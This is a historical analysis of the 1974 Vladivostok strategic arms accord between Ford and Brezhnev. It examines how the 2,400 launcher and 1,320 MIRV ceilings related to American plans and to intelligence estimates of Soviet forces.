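The two governments agreed the written terms on 10 December in a short *Aide-Mémoire* (Office of the Historian). The ceiling of 2,400 covered ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the missiles could have MIRVs, with no limit on the warheads each one carried. "We don't care if it has three or 23 warheads," Kissinger had told Brezhnev. Each side could choose its mix of weapons, but neither could build new land-based ICBM launchers.

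A heavy bomber counted as one delivery vehicle if it carried only bombs or air-to-surface missiles with a range of up to 600 kilometres. Every longer-range missile counted separately. A bomber with 20 of them would use up 20 places under the ceiling of 2,400, and 100 such bombers would use up 2,000.

The Soviets got no extra launchers to compensate for American forward-based systems or for British and French nuclear forces, though Gromyko had complained about both. The nearest thing to compensation was Ford's offer to stop basing nuclear-armed submarines at Rota, in Spain, after 1983. He intended to confirm the offer in a separate letter.

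The public learned much less at the time. Ford and Brezhnev announced in a joint statement (White House, 1974) that the new agreement would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985, and that talks on further limits "and possible reductions" would begin no later than 1980–81. The statement gave no figures because Gromyko thought it was too early to publish them. The Soviets would not even include the phrase "equal aggregates". Kissinger warned that he would have to tell the press the numbers were equal, or there would be "an explosion" at home.

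On the morning of 24 November, Ford offered a bomber rule that would count *ballistic* missiles carried by aircraft. The rule in the aide-mémoire covers all air-to-surface missiles, including cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal warned Kissinger that the Soviet text would be a significant disadvantage. He wrote that the United States was developing a cruise missile for its bombers and that each aircraft could carry 10 to 20. He urged Kissinger to challenge the wording, but it remained in the final text. *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, an insider's account in the Los Angeles Times, calls the loss of the word "ballistic" "a colossal screw-up".

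Brezhnev had already omitted the word "ballistic" at the summit. His first reply to Ford's offer included it, but his counter-proposal soon afterwards referred only to "missiles", and his closing summary left it out again. None of the Americans corrected him, and Kissinger even promised that the written version would state the terms "exactly as the General Secretary has summed it up".

### The abandoned limits on heavy missiles and long-range air-launched missiles

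The Americans had come to Vladivostok with three narrower limits in mind: 250 B-1 bombers, 288 launchers on Trident submarines and 180 heavy missiles with MIRVs. When Kissinger asked about them on the first evening, Gromyko prompted Brezhnev to insist on complete freedom to mix. Ford then offered to drop the limit on heavy missiles if the Soviets dropped any limit on what bombers could carry. This offer, which he called "a great concession", would leave the Soviets free to deploy more warheads.

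The next morning Brezhnev proposed banning bomber-carried missiles with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres. He argued that aircraft with such missiles could strike anywhere in the Soviet Union from outside its air defences. Ford said he would accept the ban if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. Kissinger told the Soviets that whether the number was 200 or 300 would make no strategic difference, but that the limit would help greatly with American politics. He added, "I don't believe you want to MIRV more than this number anyway."

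The Soviets began arguing among themselves, and the Americans overheard part of it. Alexander Akalovsky, the State Department official who drafted the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November, noted that Dobrynin favoured Ford's offer. Dobrynin told his colleagues that Kissinger was right and that the Soviet Union would not want MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles. Brezhnev, with Gromyko's support, answered that this might be so but they should keep the right to exceed that number.

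After a break of almost an hour, Brezhnev summed up the agreement without either limit. Kissinger said he would "bet any amount" that the Soviet Union would not put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles and that the United States would not build air-launched missiles with a range over 3,000 kilometres. "But it seems that weapons designers have won," he added. Brezhnev replied that each side would keep the right to proceed.

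If Dobrynin was correct about Soviet plans, the limit of 200 would not have required Moscow to give up any planned weapons, but Brezhnev still refused it. His refusal is understandable, because the agreement was to last until the end of 1985 and nobody at the talks could know what weapons the Soviet Union would want by then. A right that it did not need in 1974 might also be useful in a later negotiation. Ford hesitated over the 3,000-kilometre ban for similar reasons. He said that accepting it would look like capitulating in an area where many Americans thought the country should go forward.

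Negotiators who want to protect future options as well as current plans tend to set ceilings above the planned force. A high ceiling is therefore poor evidence that a government intends to build up to it, and critics who treated the Vladivostok ceilings of 2,400 and 1,320 as building targets assumed too much. But protecting future options also makes a ceiling less likely to stop anything, because negotiators may reject a limit even when it would not affect their current programme.

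It is less certain that these particular limits would have left current programmes unaffected. According to Lodal, the American cruise missile under development would have a range of about 3,000 kilometres, at the threshold of the proposed ban. Kissinger also lost the Soviet half of his bet, because the Soviet Union eventually put ten-warhead SS-18s in all 308 of its heavy silos.

Dobrynin may not have known what the Soviet military was planning. Brezhnev told Ford that he didn't know whether his own silos were getting deeper or shallower, and one of his generals had to draw him diagrams of how the new missiles fitted. So Brezhnev and Gromyko may have been protecting a plan that their ambassador had never seen, or an option that Soviet leaders took up later. The American notes do not show which explanation is right, because the Soviets discussed the matter privately during the break.

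The rejected limit would have allowed MIRVs on only 200 of the 308 heavy missiles. With single warheads on the rest, that force would have had 2,108 warheads instead of 3,080. The Soviets could have made up some of the difference by putting MIRVs on more of their smaller missiles, up to the ceiling of 1,320, but those carried fewer warheads each.

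## American planning papers and the choice of 2,400 and 1,320

At Vladivostok, Ford and Kissinger asked for an American ceiling about 400 above the force the United States planned to have. The papers of the National Security Council, where the president met his senior military and foreign-policy advisers, show how firm that plan was and why they wanted the extra 400. They also show that the United States proposed the MIRV ceiling and the Soviet Union the total. Before Kissinger flew to Moscow in October 1974, Ford approved a proposal for 2,200 missiles and bombers on each side, including 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev accepted the 1,320 but wanted 2,400 for the Soviet Union, as Kissinger (1974) recounted that December in *National Security Council Meeting*.

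### The planned force and its alternatives

The force of about 2,000 that Kissinger described to the council on 7 October consisted of 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 740 SLBMs and 240 B-1 bombers. Ten new Trident submarines would carry 240 of the SLBMs, and the existing Poseidon submarines would carry the rest. According to the Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, Kissinger gave Ford the exact total, 1,976, after hearing Brezhnev's offer. To reach that total, the Air Force would retire its B-52s and the Navy its 160 remaining Polaris missiles.

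Kissinger called these "the planned forces", but the projections stopped at about 1980, and he had already told the council, according to the State Department's minutes, "We have no formal program for the 1980s." Schlesinger pointed out that the new submarines and bombers would not all be in service until 1985. Kissinger thought this gap was useful, since the Soviets might fear that the United States would use its freedom to start a full-scale arms race. The figure of 2,000 was thus a reasonable projection from weapons already in development, and Ford could still change it.

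Schlesinger showed how easily the United States could raise its total. Keeping 250 B-52s would bring it to about 2,250. Keeping the Polaris missiles and more of the B-52s as well would bring it to 2,600, for about a billion dollars a year, though he promised Ford precise costs later. The planned 1,976 plus the 450 B-52s and 160 Polaris missiles that Kissinger had listed comes to 2,586, close to Schlesinger's 2,600.

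| American force | Size | Slack under 2,200 (American proposal) | Slack under 2,400 (accord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger's planned force | 2,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Planned force plus 250 B-52s | 2,250 | −50 | 150 |
| Planned force plus most B-52s and all Polaris | 2,600 | −400 | −200 |

Only the first row describes a plan. The others describe forces that Schlesinger thought the country could afford, so the −200 in the last row represents an expansion that nobody had decided on and that the accord ruled out, not a cut to anyone's programme. The American slack was therefore about 400, and the critics were right that the total required no cuts.

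They were less clearly right that it required a buildup. In *SALT Two*, Sloss (1978), who had been a deputy director of political-military affairs at the State Department until 1974, outlined a possible American force of exactly 2,400 in 1986. His force has 424 more weapons than Kissinger's 1,976: 160 Polaris missiles, 255 B-52s and nine additional B-1s. Almost all of the difference is therefore old weapons that the military would keep for longer. The Pentagon did not need new weapons, which would have cost far more, to reach 2,400.

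The government catalogue dates Sloss's paper to 1978, but he must have written it just after the summit. His latest citation is a newspaper article of 28 November 1974, and he cites a July 1974 report for Soviet demands made "earlier this year". He therefore judged the accord from press reports and published force counts, without knowing what either country would go on to build.

### Why equality mattered more than the level

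The American government had been considering equal ceilings for two years. According to the Department of Defense, the Verification Panel, the committee under Kissinger that prepared American positions, looked at three possible totals in the autumn of 1972: the current American level of 2,200, the Soviet level of 2,500, and about 1,500. Kissinger already doubted that Congress would pay for a buildup to 2,500.

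On 7 October 1974 he offered Ford an alternative to equal totals. The United States could accept 2,000 missiles and bombers against 2,200 for the Soviet Union, in return for about 300 more missiles with MIRVs. Schlesinger objected strongly. He wanted the United States to insist on equal totals first, and called the choice between 2,500 and 2,000 "a secondary issue", though he preferred 2,000. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also preferred 2,000, and wanted equal totals and "a downward trend".

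One of Schlesinger's reasons was the Jackson Amendment. Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat who favoured high defence spending, attached it to Congress's approval of the Interim Agreement in 1972. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below Soviet ones. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, Jackson wanted to strengthen the American negotiating position and give himself a standard for judging the result. The Nixon administration supported him, which a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) described as an effort to mollify hardline critics of SALT I.

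Schlesinger told Ford that the amendment "requires equal numbers", which was an overstatement because the text only "urges and requests". But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Jackson was the senator the administration most feared losing. Nixon had even let him choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks.

Schlesinger also thought that the proposed advantage in MIRVs was not worth giving up equal totals. Once a side had 600 or 700 missiles with MIRVs, he argued, another 300 were worth much less. General Brown agreed that above 600 the benefits became "academic". Schlesinger worried that "the average fellow on the Hill" would conclude that the United States had accepted an unequal treaty. Ford, who had spent 25 years in the House of Representatives, thought he could win that argument and offered to debate it on the floor of Congress. Kissinger replied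 that if 300 extra MIRVed missiles were not much help, 200 extra launchers would not do much harm either.

The sharpest exchange was about weapons the United States might never build. Schlesinger acknowledged that Congress might not fund a force larger than 2,000 but said "we should have rights" to one. Ford asked what the point of having rights was if there was no programme to use them or Congress would not pay. Schlesinger answered that the agreement would last 11 years and that a treaty should not commit a future government to inequality. His deputy, William Clements, agreed and added that the military could use the rights cheaply by keeping old weapons.

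Ford was not convinced. He reminded them that Congress had just cut $4.7 billion from the new defence spending authority he wanted, and he expected the next Congress to be worse. Schlesinger replied that Congress had never cut strategic programmes, but Ford recalled the fight over ABM defences and said "they beat us".

Kissinger continued to press for unequal totals in his talking points for the council's next meeting, on 18 October (Kissinger, 1974, *Meeting of the National Security Council*). He argued that the United States would choose fewer and better weapons anyway, so rejecting a disparity in launchers meant rejecting "what we would inevitably do without an agreement". He thought Congress, the public and the allies could understand this.

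Kissinger changed his advice after Brezhnev proposed ceilings of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. He told Ford that the extra 200 Soviet launchers would bring no meaningful strategic advantage, and that building up even to 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary. But he recommended pressing Brezhnev for equal numbers because of "the adverse political reaction you might suffer". This advice accounts for about half of the American slack, since Brezhnev's offer would have put the American ceiling 224 above the planned force of 1,976, and equality put it 424 above.

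The two sides could have had equal rights with less slack. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had suggested what Kissinger called "equal rights unequally exercised". In the version that went to Ford, each side could choose either 2,000 missiles and bombers with 1,300 MIRVed missiles, or 2,200 with 1,050. The United States would presumably have chosen the first and the Soviet Union the second. The American ceilings would then have been only 24 and 14 above the plan. But this option also banned MIRVs on heavy missiles and required the Soviet Union to give up about 300 missiles and bombers, so Brezhnev might well have refused it.

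### Iklé's warning and the difficulty of getting a lower ceiling

Near the end of the meeting on 7 October, Iklé, the head of the agency responsible for arms control, said an agreement should "not just ratify the programs on the two sides", because "it will just be rewarding the Soviet military". He wanted to bring both programmes down. Opponents of the accord made the same criticism two months later, but the officials who chose the ceilings had heard it from Iklé before they chose them.

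Kissinger had similar doubts. He said he would find it hard to defend a ceiling of 2,500 without limits on MIRVs "intellectually, to myself". According to his talking points for 18 October, an agreement on equal totals of 2,000 without MIRV limits "could hardly be called arms control". To comply, the United States would have had to retire only 54 Titan missiles and 250 older B-52s, which it already planned to retire. The accord he helped negotiate limited MIRVs but allowed 400 more missiles and bombers than this option.

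Someone at the 18 October meeting suggested allowing the Soviet Union 2,000 and the United States 1,800, and raising the numbers later if Moscow would not agree, according to the National Security Council (1974) minutes. A limit of 1,800 would have required the United States to give up 176 of its planned 1,976. Ford instead sent Moscow a proposal for 2,200. Sloss later thought that limits as much as 25 percent below those of the accord would make little strategic difference, and 25 percent below 2,400 is also 1,800.

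Kissinger's main argument against seeking a low ceiling was that the Soviets would not agree to one. He believed they planned to have about 2,500 and might accept 2,200 or 2,300. On 7 October he said the United States would have to "stonewall the negotiations and kick off a big U.S. program" to get them much lower. In his view, the Soviets would have to see American forces growing, because a threat to build would not be enough. He made the same argument on 18 October about strict limits on throw-weight, calling it a paradox that the United States could get them only by building up its own forces.

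If he was right, a government that plans no increase has little to offer in exchange for deep cuts by a rival that plans one. It can accept a ceiling near the rival's plan, or it can expand its own plan first and hope to trade the expansion away. Expanding first is risky because the talks may fail and leave both sides with more weapons. Ford also doubted that Congress would pay for it. He ended the meeting by saying that the worst outcome would be neither an agreement nor higher defence spending.

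Kissinger wanted an agreement soon, so he was not a neutral judge of what Moscow would accept. His opponents in the Pentagon complained that he cared more about whether a proposal was negotiable than about what it would achieve. But Schlesinger's estimate was similar. He doubted that the Soviets would go down to 2,000, though he thought they might accept 2,300 or 2,400.

### Two American MIRV programmes

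The American number, 1,320, fits American plans much more closely than 2,400 does. The talking points in the White House's *NSC Meeting, 10/7/1974* (1974) put the planned MIRV force at 1,286 missiles. In October, Kissinger presented American limits of 1,350 and 1,300, and Ford settled on 1,320. All three are slightly above the planned force.

Sloss, writing from outside the government, said the figure of 1,320 "appears designed to accommodate planned U.S. programs", since the Navy could deploy ten Trident submarines without the United States having to retire a Poseidon or a Minuteman III. He projected that the United States would have between 1,286 and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs in 1986. The upper figure includes 584 Minuteman IIIs, exactly the number left under the ceiling after subtracting 736 submarine missiles. He probably derived that number from the ceiling, so only the lower figure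 is useful as evidence of the plan.

Three weeks after the summit, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974), two members of Kissinger's staff, used a much larger planned force in *SALT Fact Sheet*. They told him that the Pentagon's Five-Year Defense Program projected 1,450 missiles with MIRVs by fiscal year 1983. The ceiling of 1,320 required a cut of 130 from that projection, or about 9 percent.

| Missile | October papers | Memo of 14 December |
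|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 600 |
| MX | 0 | 154 |
| Poseidon | 496 | 480 |
| Trident | 240 | 216 |
| Total | 1,286 | 1,450 |
| Slack under 1,320 | +34 | −130 |

The submarine figures differ by only one Poseidon boat and one Trident boat. The large difference is the MX, a new and heavier ICBM. Without the MX, the December programme would have been 1,296 missiles, 24 below the ceiling.

In 1974 the MX was still in research and development. According to the State Department's minutes of Ford's first review of SALT, on 14 September, Schlesinger described a larger missile that might go into existing silos or, "if we needed to", somewhere else. The Pentagon could reasonably include such a missile in its projections, but the government had not committed to deploying 154 of them. Under the accord, the Air Force could still have deployed the MX by giving up an equal number of other missiles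 with MIRVs.

Lodal knew about the smaller programme because he had taken the minutes on 18 October, when Kissinger gave the total as "nearly 1300". He and Sonnenfeldt did not explain why they now used 1,450. They were drafting a fact sheet for newspaper editors, and with the larger programme they could say that the accord would limit American MIRVs to about 10 percent below plan. They may also have taken the latest official projection, but that is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's statement in October that American projections stopped at about 1980.

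The evidence better supports the view that the government intended to build the smaller programme. According to the Department of Defense, Schlesinger was still using 550 as the programmed number of Minuteman IIIs in August 1975, and the same number appears in papers from before the summit. The October papers also guided the choice of 1,320. The claim of a 9 percent cut is arithmetically correct, but it depends almost entirely on a missile that the government might not have deployed.

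The notes for the council's meeting on 2 December contain two explanations for the high MIRV ceiling. According to Ford's notes, the ceiling was high because the Soviets had refused stricter limits for more than a year. According to Kissinger's, the United States also could not have accepted a much lower number "without jeopardizing the Trident program". The Soviets would not accept a lower MIRV limit than the Americans unless they got a higher total in return, and Ford had insisted on equal totals. Equality therefore raised the total to a level the Soviet Union would accept and the MIRV limit to a level the United States would accept.

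Kissinger's argument about Trident assumed that the military would keep all its older missiles with MIRVs. Under a ceiling of 1,100, for example, the military could still have deployed all 240 Tridents by retiring 186 Poseidons or Minuteman IIIs. General Brown had told Ford that "we have more MIRV capacity than we need" and that the Navy wasn't loading its Poseidons fully. A lower limit would have forced the services to choose among their programmes, but little in the October discussion suggests that it would have endangered the country.

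### How many missiles and bombers the United States already had

These papers give several totals for the American force in 1974. Sloss counted 2,147, the White House talking points imply about 2,210, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's fact sheet gives 2,300. The Pentagon history uses 2,200 for 1972.

These sources differ over bombers but hardly at all over missiles. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, a total of 1,710. Sloss counted 437 bombers, including 40 in storage but excluding 66 FB-111s, which were smaller than the B-52s. Kissinger's figures on 7 October add up to 450 B-52s, while his written talking points gave "almost 500". A total of 2,300 leaves 590 for bombers. The fact sheet has no breakdown, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt probably included more of the aircraft in storage.

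The total used for the existing force affects how large a buildup the accord seemed to permit. The ceiling was 253 above the existing force by Sloss's count but only 100 above it by the fact sheet's. The fact sheet's larger count made the accord look more restrictive, which suited the White House, though there is no evidence that Lodal and Sonnenfeldt chose it for that reason. Using one count or the other does not change the slack.

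The fact sheet said there was "essentially no constraint" on planned American deployments of missiles and bombers, but also that the accord would "necessitate the retirement of several hundred strategic vehicles" as new ones arrived. Both statements are correct. If the United States had kept all 2,300 vehicles and added 240 Tridents and 240 B-1s, it would have had 2,780 and would have had to retire 380 to meet the 2,400 ceiling. But nobody planned to keep all 2,300, so the fact sheet attributed to the accord some retirements that would have happened without it.

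### What the United States would have built without an agreement

In his notes for 2 December, Kissinger argued, like the defenders of SALT I, that the proper comparison was "with no agreement at all". He could cite intelligence estimates for the Soviet Union but had no equivalent for the United States. When the CIA showed Ford its projections in September, it compared two possible Soviet forces with the existing American programme. Carl Duckett of the CIA explained that its analysts had "not tried to guess what we might do".

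Kissinger made conflicting statements about the forces the United States would have without an agreement. On 18 October he argued to the council that the United States would choose fewer launchers than the Soviets even without an agreement. Later that month, by his own account, he warned Brezhnev that American forces would increase if there were none. The December fact sheet stated that American spending would have had to rise well above plan "if we decided to match" likely Soviet increases. Kissinger had an obvious reason to threaten Brezhnev with a buildup, and the fact sheet was meant to win support for the accord. He was also defending unequal totals in his argument to the council, but that argument fit existing American practice. Sloss pointed out that since the late 1960s Washington had chosen to add warheads instead of launchers.

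In August 1975, with the negotiations going badly, Schlesinger sent Ford the most specific list of what the United States might do without a treaty. The list included an extra $3 billion in the next defence budget, $2 billion of it for strategic forces. The money would pay for two Trident submarines and faster production of the B-1, among other things. He also wanted more than 550 Minuteman IIIs and faster development of a large mobile ICBM.

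Most of these measures would have produced better weapons, or the same weapons sooner. They support the view that, without an agreement, the United States would have had more MIRVs than planned, possibly more than 1,320. They are weaker evidence that it would have had more than 2,400 missiles and bombers, because that would have required keeping hundreds of old weapons as well as buying the new ones. The defence secretary was also only requesting these measures, and the president had told him that Congress was in no mood to increase the defence budget.

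### Ford's change of mind about unused rights

By 2 December, Ford had stopped questioning the value of rights that the United States did not plan to use. He told the council that, now that the two sides had set a cap, "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level", according to the National Security Council (1974) minutes. Kissinger agreed, and said that if Congress refused, it would be "buying perceived inferiority" and the administration could reuse all its earlier arguments for the defence programme.

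This is strong evidence for one part of the critics' charge. Eight weeks earlier, Ford had known that 2,000 was the planned force and had seen little point in being allowed more. Once he had an equal ceiling of 2,400, he treated a smaller American force as a shortfall, though the military facts had not changed. In the same meeting Kissinger asked what difference it made "whether the ceiling was 2400 or 2200", since both sides could destroy each other many times over at any level. Schlesinger urged him not to say so in public, because it would not help get the defence budget through Congress.

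Kissinger also had a diplomatic reason for wanting a larger budget. The accord was only a framework, and he feared the Soviets would delay the treaty if they believed the United States had no chance of reaching its ceiling. Schlesinger was asking for $94.6 billion in defence outlays for the coming year. The billion dollars a year he had mentioned in October, enough to keep 2,600 missiles and bombers, would have been about 1 percent of that. But neither he nor Ford proposed spending it to keep the old B-52s and Polaris missiles at the December meeting. They discussed inflation and procurement, and Ford said he wanted to talk separately about the substance of the request and how it would look after the agreement.

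## Intelligence estimates and Soviet records of what Moscow planned

The ceilings of 1972 and 1974 cut little or nothing from American plans, so any larger buildup they prevented would have been mainly Soviet. Nixon and Ford had to judge Soviet plans from intelligence estimates. Historians now also have some Soviet documents and interviews, though these cover land-based missiles much better than submarines.

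### Submarines the Soviet Union could have built

American briefing notes from May 1972, held by the National Security Archive, contain the main projection of a Soviet force without SALT I. According to the notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and within five years could have 80 to 85 modern boats with more than 1,000 missiles. The Interim Agreement allowed 62 boats and 950 missiles, so on these figures it prevented the Soviet Union from adding about 20 more submarines.

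This was a straight-line extrapolation. The Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern boats finished or under construction, and five years at eight or nine a year would add 40 to 45 more. But early in 1972 Kissinger's aides Odeen and Sonnenfeldt had already warned him, in *SALT and New SLBM Intelligence*, that recent estimates of Soviet submarine building were "significantly inflated". Analysts had noticed boats leaving the yards in an unusual order and concluded that construction was speeding up. Newer photographs showed that the yards had slowed down while they modified the design.

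In October 1972 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was building six to seven submarines a year, down from a peak of eight in 1970. At that rate, the same extrapolation gives 71 to 78 boats, so the agreement would have prevented 9 to 16.

CIA analysts expected the slowdown to end once the yards had switched to the new D-class submarine, and it apparently did. They counted 44 modern boats finished or under construction in October 1972. Soon after Vladivostok, the Soviet Union had probably started its 62nd, according to a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department later published. That is 18 new boats in a little over two years, or about eight a year. At that pace, the total would have reached about 84 by the time the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977. The briefing notes overstated the production rate of early 1972 but were about right on how many boats the yards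 could build in five years.

Soviet leaders may not have intended to do it. A capacity estimate assumes that a government will keep its yards on the same work regardless of cost or other priorities. The CIA's own estimate listed reasons why Moscow might not. Weapons competed for resources with each other and with the civilian economy, and a large programme might provoke an American one. The United States planned to have 2,000 missiles and bombers, though Schlesinger thought it could afford 2,600. A Soviet analyst who mistook the higher figure for the plan would have overestimated the planned force by 30 percent.

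The rapid construction after 1972 has two plausible explanations. Soviet leaders may have had a programme for more than 62 submarines, which the ceiling cut short. This fits Dobrynin's complaint in February 1972 that a freeze would look like a device for stopping a programme already under way, though he was bargaining at the time. Or Soviet leaders may have hurried to build 62 because the agreement entitled them to that many, in which case the ceiling encouraged construction, as the critics charged. CIA analysts had predicted that Soviet leaders would have "strong incentives to exercise the options open to them", partly to strengthen their position in the next round of talks.

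The submarine limit is still the part of SALT I most likely to have constrained the Soviet Union, because the Soviets apparently started their last permitted boat with almost three years of the agreement left. The limit of 950 missiles was looser. The D-class carried 12 missiles and the older Y-class 16, and the CIA calculated that 31 boats of each class would carry only 868. To get close to 950, the Soviets would have needed a submarine with more launch tubes, and in 1972 the analysts had no direct evidence of one.

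### Estimates that already assumed an agreement

The CIA's 1972 estimate includes no projection of Soviet forces without SALT I that could be compared with the briefing notes. It describes five possible Soviet forces, all of which comply with the Interim Agreement. They differ mainly in how accurate the new missiles would be and how soon they would be ready. The analysts thought the most likely outcome lay between the second and third forces, but they called all five "strictly illustrative" and admitted that they had never had solid evidence of future Soviet programmes.

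The agencies also disagreed about how strongly Moscow reacted to Washington. The heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence objected that the 1972 estimate exaggerated American influence, and that the Soviets would continue weapons research whatever the United States did. If they were right, an American buildup would not have provoked a Soviet one, and one of the usual reasons for expecting a larger force without an agreement is much weaker. According to CIA's *Watching the Bear*, estimators very rarely considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a response to American ones, but the 1972 estimate discussed this possibility at length.

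### The Soviet plan as Washington saw it in October 1974

On 7 October 1974, Kissinger gave the National Security Council a working figure of 2,500 Soviet missiles and bombers, made up of 1,400 ICBMs, 950 SLBMs and 150 bombers. According to the State Department's minutes, he described it as the level the Americans projected "under the current agreement". The missile figures almost exactly match the 1,408 ICBMs and 950 SLBMs that SALT I allowed after full replacement. American officials had therefore assumed that the Soviet Union would build everything SALT I permitted, and they used the resulting total to judge the next agreement.

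A ceiling of 2,400 required a cut of 100 from that force of 2,500. With 868 submarine missiles instead of 950, the Soviet total would have been 2,418 and the cut only 18. But 2,500 may also have been too low. Kissinger pointed out that the Soviets could dig new silos and keep their old missiles after the Interim Agreement expired. In December he told the council that they also planned at least 200 mobile ICBMs, which the accord would count.

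Soviet documents support him about the mobile missiles. The arms control researcher Podvig (2008) found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union planned to deploy about 260 Temp-2S missiles by 1985. If these were in addition to the 2,500, the ceiling would have required a cut of about 360. Moscow gave up the Temp-2S during the SALT II negotiations, though Podvig adds that the Soviets were dissatisfied with it anyway.

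The American evidence on MIRVs was firmer but pointed to a smaller programme. Carl Duckett of the CIA told the council that the Soviets would put MIRVs in 610 silos. The Soviet Union had about 1,030 silos for its smaller modern missiles, and satellites or other sources showed a new version of the SS-11 going into 420 of them. That version carried three warheads but could not aim them separately. Duckett subtracted those silos from the total, which left 610 for the new SS-17 and SS-19, missiles that could aim their warheads separately. About 300 heavy missiles might also get MIRVs, but Duckett was not sure of this and said that 610 was "all we know for sure that they want".

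Kissinger thought the Soviets planned to deploy more than 700 MIRVed missiles, because they had rejected that limit earlier in the year and "would have been crazy to turn it down" otherwise. Schlesinger suggested that they might have refused because the United States would have been allowed 1,100, and they disliked looking inferior as much as the Americans did. At Vladivostok a few weeks later, Brezhnev refused a limit on heavy missiles that his own ambassador thought the Soviets could accept without giving anything up, which supports Schlesinger's caution about inferring Soviet plans from a refusal.

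The Soviets had also asked for 1,000 MIRVed missiles in a five-year agreement. In December Kissinger told the council that this had been "their minimum program" and that the Americans had known it, but in October Duckett had firm evidence of only 610. A government may ask for more than it plans to build, to have something to concede or to keep its options open, so the request is better evidence of the most the Soviets expected to need in five years than of their minimum.

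| American evidence on Soviet plans, 1974 | Soviet force | Ceiling | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers, working figure | 2,500 | 2,400 | −100 |
| MIRVed missiles, firmly expected | 610 | 1,320 | +710 |
| MIRVed missiles, with about 300 heavy missiles added | 910 | 1,320 | +410 |
| MIRVed missiles, Soviet request for a five-year deal | 1,000 | 1,320 | +320 |

The last three rows leave out most of what the Soviets might do at sea by 1985. Brezhnev had told Kissinger in March 1974 that the Soviet Union would not test MIRVs on submarine missiles until the late 1970s. The US intelligence estimate written after Vladivostok predicted an extensive refit of the submarines through the mid-1980s, probably with MIRVed missiles. If the Soviets had 910 MIRVed missiles on land, the MIRV ceiling left room for 410 at sea, fewer than half of the 950 SLBMs they were expected to have. The ceiling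 could therefore have cut the Soviet programme in its later years, but only by limiting submarine missiles that the Soviets had not yet tested with MIRVs.

### Ford's remark and the uses of a high projection

On 2 December Ford told the National Security Council that the minimum, median and maximum intelligence projections of Soviet forces were all above the limit he had negotiated. He thought the public would approve of the accord if they knew this. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, showed him a chart and said that the projections for MIRVs were all above the agreed limit too.

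Ford asked how much of this they could safely release. Colby warned him that many of the projections were matters of judgement and "might be open to attack". Schlesinger and Kissinger then suggested statements about Soviet capacity instead. Schlesinger proposed saying that the Soviet programme could go beyond 2,400, and Kissinger that the new limits were below what the Soviets could have done without an agreement. These claims were safer because they did not depend on Soviet intentions, but for the same reason they could not show that the accord had changed anything.

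Kissinger also said that the new numbers were below those the Interim Agreement permitted. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 2,358 missile launchers, slightly fewer than the new ceiling of 2,400. His claim is true only if one adds about 150 Soviet bombers, which the Interim Agreement did not limit, to the 2,358.

An administration defending a ceiling has an incentive to cite high projections, because the higher the projection, the more missiles the agreement appears to have prevented. Once the agreement is in force, the projection can't be tested, because no one can observe what would have been built without it. In 1974 the administration also controlled which estimates the public saw, and high Soviet numbers helped justify both Schlesinger's defense budget and Ford's accord.

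High estimates were less useful during negotiations. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt complained that the inflated submarine count of early 1972 had misled the Americans about their own offer. The Americans had thought they were allowing the Soviets 43 to 45 new submarines with 690 to 720 missiles, but the real figures were probably 41 and about 604. American officials had also given Moscow the wrong numbers, which confused the Soviets and may have made them more reluctant to include submarines in the agreement.

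The intelligence agencies, not Ford's staff, produced the projections. The secret estimate written after Vladivostok also concluded that a limit of 2,400 "would require some reductions" in Soviet forces. Because the estimate was not meant to persuade the Senate, this judgement carries more weight than the public case for the accord. But "some reductions" is a much more modest claim than Ford's, and it still rests on an American guess about Soviet intentions.

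### The "small civil war"

Podvig's research allows a partial check on these guesses. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet generals, missile designers and political leaders fought so bitterly over the future of the missile force that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". One side wanted to keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which were of little use unless the Soviet Union fired first, while the other wanted missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. The leadership chose to put MIRVed missiles in hardened silos. It approved three types, largely to satisfy the rival design bureaus and to hold down the cost of converting silos.

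According to Podvig, the resulting Soviet plan was to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. In their 1974 estimate, finished shortly before Vladivostok, American analysts projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 by the mid-1980s. They lowered the range to between 6,500 and 9,000 in their estimates of 1975 to 1979. Ford was probably right that even the lowest projections were above his limits, but the lowest 1974 projection for ICBM warheads was also above the Soviet plan.

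In 1981 and 1982, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, assuming it did not comply with SALT II. The Soviet plan was for roughly 6,500, but Moscow had settled on that number years before it signed the treaty, so the difference of 3,500 can't simply be credited to SALT II. Podvig concludes that internal factors limited the programme, "not necessarily" arms control.

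Podvig's figures count warheads on land-based missiles, whereas the Vladivostok ceilings counted missiles and bombers, so the figures do not directly show how far the ceilings exceeded Soviet plans. They do allow a rough comparison for missiles with MIRVs. In 1985, when the Soviet Union had about the planned number of ICBM warheads, it had 808 ICBMs of types with MIRVs, including 30 heavy missiles that each carried a single large warhead. Under the MIRV ceiling of 1,320, that left room for 512 submarine missiles, so the land-based plan fitted comfortably. Podvig gives no equivalent plan for submarines, where the ceiling was more likely to require cuts.

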